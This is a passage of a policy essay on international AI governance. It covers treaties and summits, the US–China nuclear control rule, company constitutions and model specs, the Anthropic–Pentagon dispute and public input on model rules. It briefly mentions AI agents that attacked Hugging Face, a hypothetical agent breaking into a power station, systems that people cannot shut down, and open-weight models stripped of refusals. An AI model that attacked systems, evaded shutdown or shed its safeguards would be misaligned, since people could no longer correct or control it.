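| UN talks on autonomous weapons, since 2014 | Countries in the treaty on certain conventional weapons, including the US, China and Russia | Eleven principles of 2019, under which people stay responsible for decisions to use weapons |
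| Summits on military AI (REAIM), 2023, 2024 and 2026 | About 60 countries in 2023 and in 2024, and 35 in 2026 | Responsible use, with people accountable for what military AI does |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The US and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Open, ethical, safe and trustworthy AI |
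| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations, but no governments | An international agreement on forbidden uses and behaviours by the end of 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue, created in August 2025 | All UN members may take part | Discussion of civilian AI, informed by a scientific panel |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Secure, trustworthy and robust AI |
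| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls and outside auditors |
| US–China dialogue, agreed in September 2026 | The US and China | Talks on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents |

Nearly all the precise demands in the table concern constraint. None of these texts covers when a doctor or a welfare office should defer to a program. This is understandable, since governments mostly negotiate about harms that cross borders, but it means diplomats have hardly addressed deference, one of the three relations that a common ethic is supposed to cover.

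The texts with the most signatories tend to contain the weakest commitments. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it is hard to think of anything a government would have to stop doing to comply with it. The texts from the summits on military AI contained somewhat stronger commitments, and the countries that mattered most stopped endorsing them. Both the United States and China supported the first call to action in 2023. China did not endorse the 2024 text, and neither country endorsed the text from the 2026 summit. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments there as caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

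The talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any participating country can block a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that supported further talks, with Russia among the three opponents. A treaty without the main military powers might still be worth having. Most countries have joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, and the stigma it created has influenced some countries that haven't joined. But several of Russia's neighbours have recently left that treaty because they fear an invasion, so a ban that binds only some rivals is fragile when the danger of war rises.

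The call for red lines is more specific. Its examples of what to prohibit include letting AI systems control nuclear weapons and building systems that people cannot shut down. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation six weeks before the call's deadline.

The Global Dialogue is the only one of these processes designed to include every country. According to Carnegie Council's *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025), the Dialogue's panel of 40 experts should be balanced by region and gender, and should summarise existing research instead of doing its own. Such a panel could help with factual disagreements. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

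The White House accord comes closest to the definition of an ethic, because its signatories accept a rule that no court will enforce. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". If outside auditors publish enough of their findings, they could give companies some of the evidence they now lack about one another. But the accord covers only six companies from one country and leaves out the Chinese developers whose progress is the usual argument against slowing down.

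One agreement does have legal force for the countries that ratify it. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. Countries outside Europe, including the United States, have signed it. It does not apply to national defence.

The US–China dialogue is narrower and probably more useful than most of the others. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese "AI". A channel for incidents suits coordination problems, where both sides gain from communicating. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power station by mistake, both governments benefit if Washington can quickly explain that it was not an attack and Beijing believes it. Before the November meeting,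 Bessent also expected the two sides to share ways of testing models and keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The agreement Bessent described after the meeting is harder to assess. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent's version would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but the word "major" could leave most drone strikes outside the agreement, and neither account mentions inspections. In the same interview, Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

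### Why the nuclear rule was easier

The Biden–Xi statement is short and can't be verified, yet each country can be fairly confident that the other will keep it. The game helps to explain why. The harm from an accident with nuclear weapons would far outweigh anything a state could gain from speed, so each state has good reason to keep people in charge even if the other doesn't.

Speed also matters less to a state with nuclear-armed submarines. They can survive a surprise attack and retaliate days later, so the state need not decide within minutes. States that fear losing their leaders and missiles in a first strike have more reason to automate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. It reportedly considered making the system fully automatic, but chose to leave the last decision to a few officers in a bunker.

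Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep this power. A president who let a machine decide on nuclear war would give up the most important decision of his office. The rule required neither country to stop any known practice. It concerns one decision that very few people can make, and no company loses revenue because of it.

Hardly any of this applies to drones. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs permission to attack is then useless. Dozens of countries and many companies make drones. Each mistaken attack kills few people compared with a nuclear war, so commanders may think the risk worth taking. In the game, this combination of a large gain from speed and little harm from an accident produces the dilemma. The nuclear agreement is therefore weak evidence that rivals can agree on other limits. It may still help if the officials who negotiated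 it learn how the other side thinks about control.

The commercial case falls between the two. AI developers benefit greatly from moving fast, but a bad enough accident could harm all of them, both directly and through new laws and lost customers. The summer's incidents appear to have raised the companies' estimates of that harm, which may be why several of their leaders called for coordination within a few months of one another.

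### Rules that companies write

Most countries build no frontier models and have little say in the rules. Michael Breen of Anthropic told a Carnegie Council audience that he worked at one of "a tiny number of organizations" that can see the frontier at all. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and has offered developing countries help and open-source models. The offer also serves China's interests, since countries that build on Chinese models will depend less on American ones.

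Meanwhile, a few companies have written rules for how their models treat hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has published successive versions of its Model Spec since 2024. These documents, which the companies use in training, address all three relations in *The Age of AI*.

Both documents contain constraints that no user can lift, such as a ban on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass killing. Both documents also affect how far people defer to AI. The Model Spec forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. The constitution asks Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, and to encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. The constitution also allows Claude to object openly to an instruction, but not to resist its developer's legitimate efforts to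 stop or retrain it. The Model Spec likewise rules out evading shutdown.

The case that these documents already amount to a working common ethic is stronger than it first appears. They are much more specific than any summit declaration, and they apply across borders. People in Nigeria and Peru who ask for help with a nerve agent should both be refused, without the two countries needing a treaty. The companies also test the rules in a huge number of real conversations and can correct a bad rule within months. Two fierce competitors also arrived at similar rules on weapons and human control without signing an agreement.

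The models don't always follow the principles in these documents, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed, but people sometimes break every ethical code too. A more serious objection is that each document is only one company's policy. Anthropic's safety pledge lasted less than three years before competition helped to end it, and the rules for its models could change in the same way. Anthropic's constitution concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. It also covers only Anthropic's general models and does not fully apply to some of its specialised ones.

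Users have not meaningfully agreed to these rules either. They can switch to another chatbot, but the differences are hard to see, and someone whose bank or welfare office uses the model cannot switch. The overlap between the two documents may be the beginning of a common ethic among developers, but for everyone else these are rules that other people set.

In early 2026, a dispute with the American military tested the power and legitimacy of company rules. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to replace it, and nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist.

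An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights. But a company doesn't have to help, and a refusal is easier to defend than a demand because the government can still look elsewhere. That also means one company's refusal achieves little if a rival accepts the contract. Those who share Anthropic's view of autonomous weapons would do better to persuade Congress to set a rule, which would apply to every supplier and have the authority a company lacks.

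Different rules need different kinds of authority. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help make a nerve agent, so it matters little that nobody voted on the rule against it. Authority matters much more when reasonable people disagree, for example about whether a chatbot should encourage a teenager to keep a secret from her parents, or how it should describe a disputed border.

Companies have tried to get public input on such questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, but put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles and found it about as capable as a comparable model and less biased. The company later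 added a principle on disability to the rules for its products.

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to difficult questions, and compared their rankings with the Model Spec. It changed the document in some places, declined to change it in others, and published its reasons. Publishing the refusals is an improvement because outsiders can then criticise them.

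These exercises show that ordinary people can contribute usefully to such rules, but they hardly make the rules democratic. A thousand people is enough for a survey, but nearly all users still have no say, and Anthropic's participants all came from one country. In both cases, the company also chose the questions and decided which answers to use. Legislatures could make the most important decision, which is what questions a company may not settle alone, such as what a chatbot may tell voters during an election. But their laws would apply only in their own countries, and some governments would use the power to silence critics.

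Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, offer countries another way to set their own rules. A health ministry without the money to build a model could adapt one to its own language and views about families and doctors. But it would inherit whatever the original developer had trained into the model. China, for example, requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Anyone else can also download the model and modify it so that it no longer refuses to help with weapons.
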